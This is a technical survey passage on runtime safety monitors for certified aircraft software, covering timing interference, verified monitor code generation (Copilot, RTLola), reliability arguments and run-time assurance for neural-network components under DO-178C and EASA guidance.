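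Sharing a chip also complicates approval because adding circuits normally means rebuilding the chip's whole configuration, and the design software may then place the old controller's circuits differently. Signals inside the controller could take longer to arrive, although its design has not changed. Compiling a monitor into the host's program causes a similar problem. Engineers can lock the old circuits in place or check their timing again, but a proof that the monitor never writes to the controller does not replace either step.

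In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues put their monitor for superARTIS, a large uncrewed helicopter, on a separate programmable chip, where it shared no processor time or memory with the control software. It checked whether the helicopter stayed inside its permitted area and whether its position sensors agreed. Each of the monitor's three sets of rules needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts.

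The helicopter's data logger already collected what the monitor needed and had spare capacity, so the team had the logger forward the data to the monitor. They judged the extra load irrelevant. On an approved aircraft, this would still be a change to the logger. Baumeister and colleagues note that the monitor could instead have read the buses leading to the logger, without changing the logger.

The separation also adds delay. The monitor checks some rules once a second, and it can send those results only when the next data arrive. At the helicopter's highest sensor rate of 100 readings per second, a violation could go unreported for about 1.01 seconds, however fast the chip is. That delay seems acceptable for a slowly drifting position estimate, but it would be far too long for the steering task, which has a 15-millisecond deadline.

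One version of R2U2 falls between a reserved core and a separate computer. *Unobtrusive Software and System Health Management with R2U2* describes observers on a dedicated co-processor with 16 or 64 cores, which reads the host's variables directly from shared memory. The host does no extra computing and needs no probes. But the host and co-processor still compete for memory, and the FAA's exception for co-processors excludes those that share memory with the host. An applicant would have to analyse this arrangement much like a monitor on a spare core.

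### Timing that is composable by design

Engineers can avoid most of this analysis if they design for independence from the beginning. In a time-triggered system, every task and message has a fixed time slot. Memory access can be scheduled the same way. Suppose four cores take turns, each with a slot of 5 cycles, and an unused slot stays empty. A core that just misses the start of its slot waits 19 cycles and then needs 5 for the access, so the worst case is 24 cycles whether the other cores are busy or idle.

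If every shared resource works this way and the cores share no cache, adding a monitor on an idle core does not change the host's timing by even one cycle. Timing anomalies can still occur inside the host, but they no longer matter when assessing the change because they occur in the same way with and without the monitor.

However, a memory access that would take 5 cycles on an otherwise idle processor now takes 14.5 on average, because the core has to wait for its slot. A program that used to spend a fifth of its time on memory would take 1.38 times as long. The flight computer's guidance task can slow down by only 25 per cent and still meet its deadline, so it would miss the deadline if the operator switched to such a system just to accommodate a monitor.

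Some processors apply the same principle to instructions, executing one from each program in strict rotation. Others, like the SIC core in the previous section, make delays easier to bound without keeping them constant. Time-triggered buses can also include a guardian, a separate circuit that blocks a device from transmitting outside its slot, so even a faulty monitor cannot flood the bus.

Few systems in service have these features throughout. Most commercial chips let any core use the memory when it is free, because this makes typical programs faster. An operator cannot change that with software alone, and replacing the processor would invalidate far more evidence than adding the monitor would. Reserved slots are more common on buses and in partitioned systems, but only where the designers planned for them.

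### When the monitor may act

In the designs discussed so far, data flows mostly from the host to the monitor. A monitor that can respond to a violation also needs a path back to the host, and a fault in the monitor can reach the host through that path, even if the two run in separate partitions or on separate hardware.

On the Swift, which already had flight certification, R2U2 had only a read-only connection to the system bus. On NASA's Autonomy Operating System, it could publish its results to the bus for other software to use. Rozier and Schumann considered both arrangements unobtrusive because the two platforms had different requirements, but a regulator would have to assess them quite differently. The observer of Casimiro and colleagues also sends information back to its host, reporting missed deadlines by writing to memory that the host's software reads.

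On a CAN bus that carries 500,000 bits per second, even a lowest-priority warning from the monitor can delay a steering command by up to 0.27 milliseconds. A standard message with 8 bytes of data can take that long to send, and no other message can interrupt it. If the warning has the highest priority and the monitor sends it endlessly, the steering command may never get through. The host also needs code to receive the warning and respond, so the operator can no longer say that the approved code is unchanged.

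The FAA encourages applicants to consider a "safety net" that is independent of the multicore processor and can include passive monitoring and recovery functions. A separate computer suits this role well because a failure of the main processor is unlikely to disable it too. However, this separation does not protect the host from the monitor once the monitor can take control.

Designers can limit the monitor's connection back to the host. The monitor could request a switch to the backup over a single wire instead of sending commands over the bus, and the host could read that wire once per cycle at a fixed time. Engineers can then include the time for this read in the host's timing analysis from the start. A broken monitor cannot add further delay, but it can still request the backup when nothing is wrong or fail to request it when something is.

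## Whether the monitor deserves the trust placed in it

A monitor that runs on separate hardware and does not affect the host's timing can still be wrong. Its specification may not describe the real hazard, its code may not match the specification, or a single fault may break both the monitor and the host. These errors matter most when the monitor acts on what it finds. As Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues note in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, if the monitor starts emergency procedures, the safety of the whole system depends on it.

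### Getting the specification right

Goodloe argues that specifications should come from the system's requirements and safety analysis, and that experts in the field should validate them. One of Goodloe's examples is a monitor for aircraft that plan their own routes. It checks that a planned manoeuvre keeps two aircraft a horizontal distance D apart, typically 5 nautical miles. NASA researchers had already found a formula for this, tested it in simulations and proved theorems about it. Goodloe's group rewrote it in Copilot's stream language:

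s · v ≥ ε × (√(s · s − D²) / D) × det(s, v)  and  ε × det(s, v) ≤ 0

Here s is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is their relative velocity after the manoeuvre. The product s · v is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. The determinant det(s, v) measures sideways movement, and ε is 1 or −1, depending on which side they pass on.

Suppose the aircraft are 13 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots. The square root is √(13² − 5²) = 12, so the formula accepts the manoeuvre only if the aircraft move sideways relative to each other at 200 knots or more. At exactly 200 knots, they pass 5 nautical miles apart.

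Goodloe's group used an automatic prover to check several simple properties that a correct specification should have. One is that reversing both s and v gives the same answer for the same ε, so the two aircraft agree even though each sees the other from the opposite side. Another is that only one value of ε can satisfy the formula, so they also agree on which side to pass.

The second property is false as printed. If the aircraft are flying directly apart, det(s, v) is zero and both values of ε satisfy the formula. The prover would have rejected it in this form, so the group probably proved a version with an extra condition. The exception is easy to miss but harmless, because aircraft flying apart can pass on either side.

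Some mistakes are more serious. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, specify a monitor for ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Beyond 14 nautical miles, the bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees. In the printed specification, the stream for this rule is true when the error is above 0.8, and the alarm goes off when the stream is false. The monitor would therefore raise the alarm for accurate data and stay silent for inaccurate data. The Copilot engine monitor described earlier had the same kind of reversal. (The printed specification also uses names that it never defines, so it is probably not exactly what the team compiled.)

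A single test with bad data would catch a reversed condition in the specification, but a proof that the code matches the specification would not. Goodloe and colleagues list several such checks for Copilot, including an interpreter that runs a specification before compilation. Copilot also has theorem-proving tools again. Perez and colleagues reported in 2020 that the team had removed the earlier ones because they depended on unmaintained software.

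A monitor with a correct formula can also give wrong results if the host sends it bad data. Goodloe recommends asking early whether the data use the same coordinate system as the specification and whether they need filtering. Scott and colleagues verified a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to other aircraft. The monitor reads its four distance and time thresholds from the host, so if the host supplies a threshold ten times too small, the proof about the code still holds but the warning comes too late.

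### Checking Copilot's generated code

Copilot's developers first tested the generated C code on random specifications. By 2016, Copilot also produced a contract for each C function, stating what the function should compute, and a separate tool proved that the function met it. Engineers sometimes had to edit these contracts by hand.

Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023) introduced a more automatic tool, CopilotVerifier, in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*. It produces a separate proof for each monitor instead of proving the compiler correct for every possible program. The team finished the tool in just under a year, while such compiler proofs have typically taken several people several years.

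The proof is a bisimulation. It shows that two systems start in matching states, and that each step takes them from matching states to matching states. Here the two systems are the Copilot specification, which works on streams, and the C program, which keeps recent values in fixed-size buffers. If a stream needs k values, its buffer has k places, and the marker `idx` gives the current position. At step n, the states match if, for every i from 0 to k − 1,

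value of the stream at n + i = buffer[(idx + i) mod k]

where "mod k" means that positions past the end of the buffer wrap round to the beginning.

Scott and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that averages five temperatures, all initially 19.5 degrees, and turns the heating off if the average exceeds 21. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the heating turns off. The next reading, 5.9, brings the average down to 20.5.

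CopilotVerifier checks this monitor in two stages:

1. It checks that the buffer's five starting values equal the first five values of the stream.
2. It assumes that the states match at some arbitrary step, with symbols in place of actual temperatures. It then advances both systems by one step and proves that they still match, and that both call the same alarm functions with the same values.

The second stage has 44 small proofs, 30 of which show that the code never reads or writes outside its buffer. Because the starting step is arbitrary, the result holds for runs of any length.

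The tool found several faults in Copilot, all since corrected. Some generated code accessed memory incorrectly, and one function returned 1 for an input of zero when the specification required 0. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory faults.

The proof still depends on several assumptions:

- **Compiler:** CopilotVerifier analyses the output of the Clang compiler with optimisation turned off. If engineers turn it on or use another compiler for the aircraft, they have to trust that the compiled program behaves the same way.
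- **Decimal arithmetic:** By default, the tool proves that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. This does not show that rounding errors are harmless or that the monitor never divides by zero.
- **Inputs:** Engineers can tell the tool to assume a property of the host's data, such as an upper limit. If the host exceeds that limit, the proof may not apply.
- **Alarm functions:** The tool assumes that these functions, which the host's engineers write, do not change the monitor's memory.

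### RTLola and its simpler relative

The superARTIS helicopter's monitor used RTLola, another stream language for monitors. RTLola extends an older language, Lola, in which all inputs arrive together at each step. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a compiler that translates Lola into the programming language Rust and adds notes for an automatic prover. The prover then shows that the monitor computes the right values, has no memory errors and does not get stuck. Every trial either produced a proof or revealed an error in the specification, although proof times varied greatly even for the same monitor.

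The paper gives an example of how translation can go wrong. Stream b is its own previous value plus 1, and stream a is the current value of b plus 1. If both start from zero, b should be 1, 2, 3 and a should be 2, 3, 4. If the program calculates a before updating b, a is 1, 2, 3 instead. The compiler therefore has to work out which streams depend on which.

This proof method covered Lola, and *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) called for further research on RTLola, which also handles real-time data. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) made RTLola monitors much faster. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the current tools, describes checks that keep a monitor's memory use within limits however long it runs.

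Torens and colleagues generated Rust code from RTLola specifications and compared the process with DO-178C's objectives. They argue that several objectives, including the one that code must match its specification, are met because compilation is automatic. But the code printed in their own example does not match its specification. For a distance of r metres, the specification gives the bearing error as arctan(370.4 / (r − 370.4)), while the printed code computes 370.4 / r − arctan(370.4). At 14 nautical miles, the specification gives about 0.014 and the code gives about −1.55.

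The error may be only in the printed excerpt, but it is a reason not to accept automatic compilation as sufficient evidence. The team also designed the code for people to read, with comments linking each part to the specification, so a careful reviewer could find such an error.

### What these proofs leave out about timing

CopilotVerifier's proof matches step n of the specification with the nth call to the monitor's C function, regardless of when that call happens or how long it takes. If the host calls the Copilot engine monitor at the wrong interval, the proof still holds, but the monitor checks the wrong property.

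Proving that a program eventually finishes does not show that it finishes within 2 milliseconds. A correct monitor can also report late if its specification refers to future readings. In one of Finkbeiner and colleagues' examples, a drone counts as too low only if its previous, current and next altitude readings are all below a limit. The monitor must wait for the next reading, which adds a whole sampling period to the detection latency.

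Engineers therefore need separate evidence for the monitor's WCET. Copilot generates C code without loops or recursion, which should make static analysis fairly easy on a simple processor. For the NASA drone monitors, however, the evidence came from tests and measurements. CopilotVerifier also replaces the alarm functions with empty stand-ins, so its proof does not cover the real ones.

DO-178C requires developers to consider worst-case timing when they check that source code is accurate and consistent. For this objective, Torens and colleagues address memory and arithmetic overflow but give no time limit.

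Monitors that check the host's timing need the same evidence. *Automatic Co-Synthesis of Hardware and Software Safety Monitors for Embedded Systems* (Rezvani, 2024) describes how to generate and formally check monitors from near-English statements, with a separate language for timing requirements such as the length of a pulse. Proving that a monitor measures a pulse correctly does not show how soon the monitor will report a bad one.

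### One fault that breaks both

A monitor with perfect code is useless if the host's failure disables it. Goodloe recommends putting the monitor and host in separate fault-containment regions, which are parts of a system designed so that a fault in one cannot spread to another. Physical separation is the easiest way to do this, but the monitor needs data from the host, and faults can spread through the connection that carries it.

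A processor or power supply shared by the monitor and the system it checks can stop both at once. A shared sensor can be worse, because the monitor keeps running and reports no fault. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses the Airbus A330 that pitched down in October 2008. Its software used a poor algorithm to filter out false spikes in angle-of-attack data and had no differently designed backup. Littlewood and Rushby warn that such sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are independent.

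The ADS-B monitor avoids this by using a second sensor. Aircraft report their own ADS-B positions, which an attacker can fake, so the monitor compares them with measurements from active surveillance equipment. The rules require a new comparison every ten seconds.

Even this comparison assumes some independence. The standard allows six errors of between 69 and 185 metres and combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 367 metres. This suits unrelated errors, but if a common cause pushed all six in the same direction, they would add up to 846 metres.

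### A monitor that is possibly perfect

If the host and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 situations, they will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments have found that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. One reason is that some situations are harder than others for any program.

Suppose 1 situation in 100 is hard, and each program fails in a tenth of the hard ones and never in the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 situations overall. But even if they fail independently within the hard situations, both fail with probability

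1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is 100 times the figure from simple multiplication.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for a monitor simple enough that it might have no critical faults. They call such a monitor "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor never fails in a way that matters for safety, though it need not meet every detailed requirement. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could shut down the reactor. One had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The other was much simpler and did not depend on software.

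Let pA be the probability that the host fails in a randomly chosen situation, and pB the probability that the monitor is imperfect. A perfect monitor never fails, so both can fail only if the host fails and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, and does not depend on which situation comes up. For known values of pA and pB, the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

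probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect monitor fails every time the host does.

Suppose each flight hour is one situation, a host fails dangerously with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour because of design faults, and its monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹, the limit for a catastrophic failure, would require a monitor with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect.

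A claim that a monitor is probably perfect needs strong evidence, which could include a formal specification, a proof that the code matches it and a long record of tests without failure. But the reversed ADS-B alarm would make a monitor imperfect however good the proof of its code, and so would sometimes reporting too late to prevent harm. Several later studies examine claims of perfection, including *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. Burns and Littlewood (2010) extend the approach to real-time systems in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*.

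Uncertainty about the figures can reintroduce dependence. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to be good or poor. Good developers would make both figures a tenth of those in the illustration, and poor ones would make both 1.9 times as high. The averages are still 10⁻⁵ and 1 in 100, but the average of their product is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and Rushby show how to calculate a cautious limit in such cases under certain assumptions.

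Their calculation also leaves out hardware failures, so engineers have to add the risk from a shared sensor or power supply separately.

### When the monitor acts without cause

Littlewood and Rushby note that letting either of two systems trigger a response makes missed failures rarer but can make unnecessary responses more common. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs money but is not usually dangerous, because the reactor has a safe state, which an aircraft in flight may not have.

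Suppose the monitor in the illustration can switch to a backup, and 1 switch in 50 ends in a dangerous failure. The monitor switches by mistake once in 100,000 hours. A sensor fault that misleads both the host and the monitor occurs once in a million hours.

| Cause of a dangerous failure | Without the monitor, per hour | With the monitor, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The host fails and the monitor misses it | 10⁻⁵ (no monitor to catch it) | 10⁻⁷ |
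| A sensor fault misleads both | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| The monitor catches a failure, but the switch goes wrong | None | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The monitor switches by mistake, and the switch goes wrong | None | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The monitor makes the aircraft about seven times safer, much less than the hundredfold improvement in the first row. If the monitor switched by mistake once in 1,000 hours, the total would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the aircraft would be nearly twice as dangerous as it would be without a monitor.

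The aerospace guideline ARP6539 covers developing monitors for complex flight controls. According to Torens and colleagues, it recommends making monitors resistant to nuisance trips (unnecessary activations) and allowing for the time they need to confirm a fault and respond.

Making a monitor less likely to respond by mistake can also make it slower to respond to a real fault. Suppose a monitor samples every 10 milliseconds, and noise makes 1 sample in 1,000 look bad. If it acts on a single bad sample, it will respond by mistake about 360 times an hour. If it waits for three in a row, this falls to about once in 2,800 hours, but the response is delayed by another 20 milliseconds. The improvement depends on the noise in each sample being independent. A loose connector that corrupts a full second of data would still trigger a mistaken response.

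Attackers could also trigger the monitor's response deliberately. Goodloe warns that if false data can make a monitor intervene, the intervention itself may disable the system.

A monitor's mistakes do less harm when its response is milder. In Torens and colleagues' design, when the monitor cannot confirm a position, it can block certain warnings or manoeuvres instead of switching off the whole traffic-avoidance function. For example, it can let the function suggest a turn but not a climb. This works because the pilot can still see other traffic, and losing part of the function is acceptable. It would not work for a steering system that has to keep producing commands.

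### What assurance level a monitor needs

Under DO-178C, a monitor that only writes to a log nobody relies on could have a low software level. A monitor that warns the crew would usually need at least level C, because losing a warning normally counts as a major failure.

A monitor that takes control from the host needs more assurance. Torens and colleagues say that such a monitor may allow the complex function it supervises to have a lower assurance level, but that the monitor itself must meet the highest level required of the function. This is level A if failure of the function would be catastrophic.

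Developers still have to do this work when they use a generator. To get credit for the generator, they can have it qualified under DO-330, a companion standard for software tools. DO-330 has five levels and treats code generators strictly because they can introduce errors into flight software. Torens and colleagues left qualification for future work and propose conventional reviews and tests of the generated code, without credit for the generator. DO-333, another companion standard, explains how to use formal proofs as evidence, but Scott and colleagues say there are few examples of this in practice.

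NASA classifies software on its own scale, whose letters do not match those of DO-178C. NASA treats Copilot as Class D, which covers research and technology software, and requires the critical monitors it generates to meet the stricter Class C. The tool can have a lower class than its output because engineers also provide evidence about each monitor. Scott and colleagues report that missions have used Copilot's code at Class C, and consider CopilotVerifier essential to justifying that use.

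This is operational use, but it is not civil certification. In 2026, Scott and colleagues were still working on how to present their proofs so that auditors would accept them. CopilotVerifier can now print each small proof with a description of what it establishes, which engineers can use in an assurance case. The team plans to revise the format with auditors.

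## Whether a monitor can support approval of a learned component

The monitors described so far mostly check software that engineers wrote line by line. The usual evidence for approval is a poor fit for a learned component, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image.

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise the code's branches. A neural network's code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "find the runway in rain" to particular weights, and a single test image may run every line of the code.

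Counting branches inside the network doesn't help much either. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero. A network with three layers of 50 such units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) combinations of active and inactive units. A small set of tests could switch every unit on and off at least once and still leave almost all the combinations untested.

EASA (2026) acknowledges, in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, that the usual method of passing requirements down from a system to its parts may not fully describe how a learned component behaves. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority, in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, considers current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

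EASA also wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing these conditions into boxes and checking how much data falls in each. Describing a landing aircraft's position and attitude takes six numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals would give a million boxes, and the 6,410 training images in a runway-detection study described below could fill at most 0.6 per cent of them. Including weather and time of day would multiply the number of boxes again.

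### Run-time assurance

Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, propose moving much of the burden of proof away from the complex function. If a simpler mechanism can keep the system within safe limits whatever the complex function does, engineers can concentrate on verifying that mechanism. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor can hand control from a less trusted function to a trusted backup. For an aircraft that a neural network steers along the ground, it works like this:

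1. The network reads a camera image and proposes a steering command.
2. The monitor checks the command and the aircraft's state, using data from sensors that engineers trust.
3. While the checks pass, a switch sends the network's command to the wheels.
4. If a check fails, the switch connects the backup, which might simply brake to a stop.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed to let engineers test experimental controllers safely. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites Sha's 2001 account, in which a decision module switches to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed a similar design for advanced flight controls and called it run-time assurance. Engineers had identified it as a key technology by 2002.

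ASTM International later published F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of complex functions, originally in uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 revision, F3269-21, has the same four parts as the taxiing example, and Torens and colleagues note that its complex function can be a learned one. The full architecture also separates assured data from unassured data.

### Switching while the backup can still help

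The monitor has to act before the aircraft is in danger. In an example from Clark and colleagues, two aircraft must stay more than 5 miles apart. If x and y are the distances between them along two axes, the unsafe states are those where

x² + y² ≤ 25

But an aircraft can be outside that circle and already certain to enter it, whether it turns left, turns right or flies straight. A monitor that waited for the separation to fall to 5 miles would therefore switch too late.

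The calculation is easier on the ground. An aircraft moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 5 metres per second and 1 metre per second squared, this is 12.5 metres. If the aircraft is approaching a stop line, the monitor has to switch with at least that distance left, plus the distance the aircraft travels before the brakes respond.

An argument for approval then has to establish four things:

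- The backup can keep the aircraft safe from every state in which the monitor leaves the network in control.
- The monitor switches before the aircraft leaves those states, whatever the network commands.
- The monitor's information about the aircraft is accurate enough.
- The switch and the backup work.

None of these depends on how good the network is. Even if the network produced random commands, the aircraft would be safe, although it would keep stopping. This is the strongest case for using a monitor to support approval, because the monitor replaces a question nobody can answer about the network with several that engineers can tackle. Whether the added mechanism preserves timing is still in question, so the problems described in earlier sections still apply. Lee Pike, who helped to develop Copilot, wrote the 2013 study's chapter on that question.

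The third condition is the hardest to meet when the network's job is perception. A monitor can check a speed limit with a wheel sensor, but it can't easily check whether a network has correctly identified the runway. In flight, the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the network's output for each image, and if another device could reliably provide one, there would be little need for the network.

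### What each type of check can prove

Engineers have therefore developed monitors that look for signs that a network may be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors of operating conditions, of unfamiliar inputs and of the model's own behaviour. The table compares these with an envelope check.

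| What the monitor checks | What a pass shows | What can still go wrong | If engineers retrain the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the system stays in a safe envelope | The system is safe for now, if the monitor's data are accurate | The data are wrong, or come from the network itself | The check usually stays valid |
| Whether operating conditions are as specified | The network is being used as its designers intended | The network fails in permitted conditions | The check stays valid if the conditions do |
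| Whether the input resembles the training data | Test results are relevant to this input | The network fails on a familiar input | Engineers recalculate the limits if the data changed |
| Whether the network's confidence or internal signals look normal | This result resembles earlier correct ones | The network is confidently wrong | Engineers have to set the limits again |

Rules about operating conditions are the easiest of the last three to verify, because an engineer can write them down and test them. They can be as simple as checking the clock.

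An image's resemblance to the training data is indirect evidence that the network is right about it, because networks sometimes fail on images much like those used in training and sometimes succeed on unfamiliar ones. Someone who has measured a network's error rate on familiar images can use a monitor that checks for this resemblance to argue that the measured rate still applies, but not to show that the network is right about the current image.

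A network's confidence score is even weaker evidence. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks often give wrong answers too high a confidence score. *GURU* cites a 2019 finding that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check would be most useful. Even an accurate score only describes an average. If a network is right in 99 per cent of the cases it scores at 99 per cent, the score can't show which case in a hundred is wrong.

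Other monitors compare the results of several networks or look for inconsistencies, such as a runway that vanishes from one image to the next. These can catch errors that a confidence score misses, but several networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

### A network that follows the runway centreline

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies run-time assurance to aircraft taxiing. From each image taken by a simulated camera on the aircraft's wing, a network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller used these estimates to steer. All the tests took place in the X-Plane flight simulator.

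The team varied the starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. In clear conditions at 9 a.m., almost no runs succeeded with a 30-foot limit, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. Runs that started left of the centreline did better than those that started right of it. Because raising the limit by 20 feet turned near-total failure into complete success, the limit has to be based on the size of the runway and the aircraft, not on how often the network can meet it.

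With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The training images had all been bright, and early-morning images were much darker. By 3 p.m., the aircraft's own shadow was clearly visible on the ground. Nobody could have found this weakness by reading the network's code, but once engineers knew about it, they could add a simple rule about the time of day.

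He and colleagues used R2U2 as the monitor. Its rules included a speed limit of 5 metres per second and a limit of three brief excursions in the network's output within any 20 seconds. After a violation, the switch could select a simpler way of estimating position, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

These properties are hard to write. For example, one rule was meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasted more than 10 seconds. As printed, it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 degrees or less. A steady error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so it would violate the rule immediately, while an error of 11 degrees could last 9 seconds without violating it.

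A bigger problem is that the monitor's figures for distance and heading in this study came from the network itself. If the network estimated that the aircraft was on the centreline when it was 40 feet to the left, the monitor would not detect the error. He and colleagues say that a more realistic version would include other signals, such as GPS and runway maps.

A second sensor can support a safety claim even if it is less accurate than the network. Suppose its error is at most 15 feet. To guarantee that the aircraft stays within 40 feet of the centreline, the monitor has to raise an alarm when the sensor reads 25 feet. At that reading, the aircraft could be only 10 feet from the centreline, so the monitor will stop some aircraft that are well within the limit.

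The team also simulated dirt on the camera lens. It did no harm in many parts of the image, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. Their monitor compares the position of any dirt with a map of these risky areas, so that it doesn't shut off the network for every speck. The map depends heavily on how the network was trained, so engineers would need a new one after retraining. The study is a good demonstration of how to design such a monitor, but it doesn't show how well one performs, because the team reported no rates for missed failures or false alarms.

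### Missed errors and false alarms

Dario and colleagues designed an experiment to compare monitors on those terms. They trained a small network to find runways in 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. Each image passed through three monitors in turn:

1. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude fitted a normal landing approach.
2. The second checked four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, against their usual ranges in the training images.
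3. The third compared signals inside the network with those recorded when it had found runways correctly.

The team also made fifteen altered versions of each test image, with effects such as fog, blur and noise. Fog was outside the specified operating conditions, but the first monitor could not detect it because it had no weather data. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in the original training set met the specified landing conditions, so the team discarded the rest.

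They scored each monitor on how many dangerous images it rejected, how many it let through, and how many harmless ones it rejected. These measures matter more than how well a monitor spots unfamiliar images, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on 30 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of familiar ones. The monitor rejects 90 per cent of unfamiliar images and 4 per cent of familiar ones. The 4 per cent is what would result if each of four image properties ruled out a different 1 per cent of familiar images. Within each group, the monitor is equally likely to reject an image whether the network is right or wrong about it.

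| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Network is wrong | 990 | 300 | 1,290 |
| Errors the monitor rejects | 40 | 270 | 310 |
| Errors the monitor misses | 950 | 30 | 980 |
| Correct results the monitor rejects | 3,920 | 630 | 4,550 |

This monitor looks excellent at detecting unfamiliar images, but it misses 76 per cent of the network's errors because most of them occur on familiar ones. About 94 per cent of its alarms are for correct results. At ten images a second, it would reject an image roughly every two seconds.

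Waiting for several rejections in a row would help less here than in the earlier example of random noise, because successive images of the same runway look very similar, so a false alarm on one is likely to be repeated on the next. A monitor that uses the network's internal signals might do better on familiar images, since it can respond directly to the network's mistakes.

### When the right answer is known for every input

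*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stronger guarantee for a different kind of task. ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, takes its advice from tables computed in advance. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes. A neural network can approximate the tables in far less space, but a wrong answer could send an aircraft towards the traffic it should avoid.

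Before the system goes into service, engineers run the network on every entry in the original tables and save the correct answer in a smaller table, called the safety net, wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified public versions of the system. The networks gave the right answer for 99.65 per cent of the table entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77 per cent for vertical ones. The vertical tables have about 36 million entries, so the safety net has to hold roughly 800,000 corrections. Together, the networks and safety net took up about 5 mebibytes for horizontal manoeuvres and 223 mebibytes for vertical ones.

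With this design, the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the combined answers are just as correct. So for this task, the architecture removes the need to trust the network.

The guarantee covers only the points in the tables. Real measurements fall between those points, so an applicant would also have to justify how the software rounds them. The full operational tables would be roughly 30 to 10,000 times as large as the simplified ones. The method also needs a correct answer for every possible input, which rules out most camera images, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

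### What European regulators are preparing

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

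Until rules are in force, applicants can use EASA's concept papers, which are guidance rather than law. EASA published the second issue in 2024 and can refer to it in individual certification projects. The second issue separates "learning assurance", the evidence about data and training, from "safety risk mitigation", which deals with the risk that remains because people cannot fully understand the network. A monitor seems to belong mainly under safety risk mitigation, as an addition to the evidence about training.

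EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance in June, extending it to advanced automation, where there may be no person present to supervise. Without a pilot to serve as the backup, run-time assurance would need an automatic one.

In its list of questions for applicants, EASA also asks how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This is a broader task than run-time assurance. An airline might detect a gradual change in its camera images by comparing months of flights, but it needs a different monitor to stop a single bad steering command.

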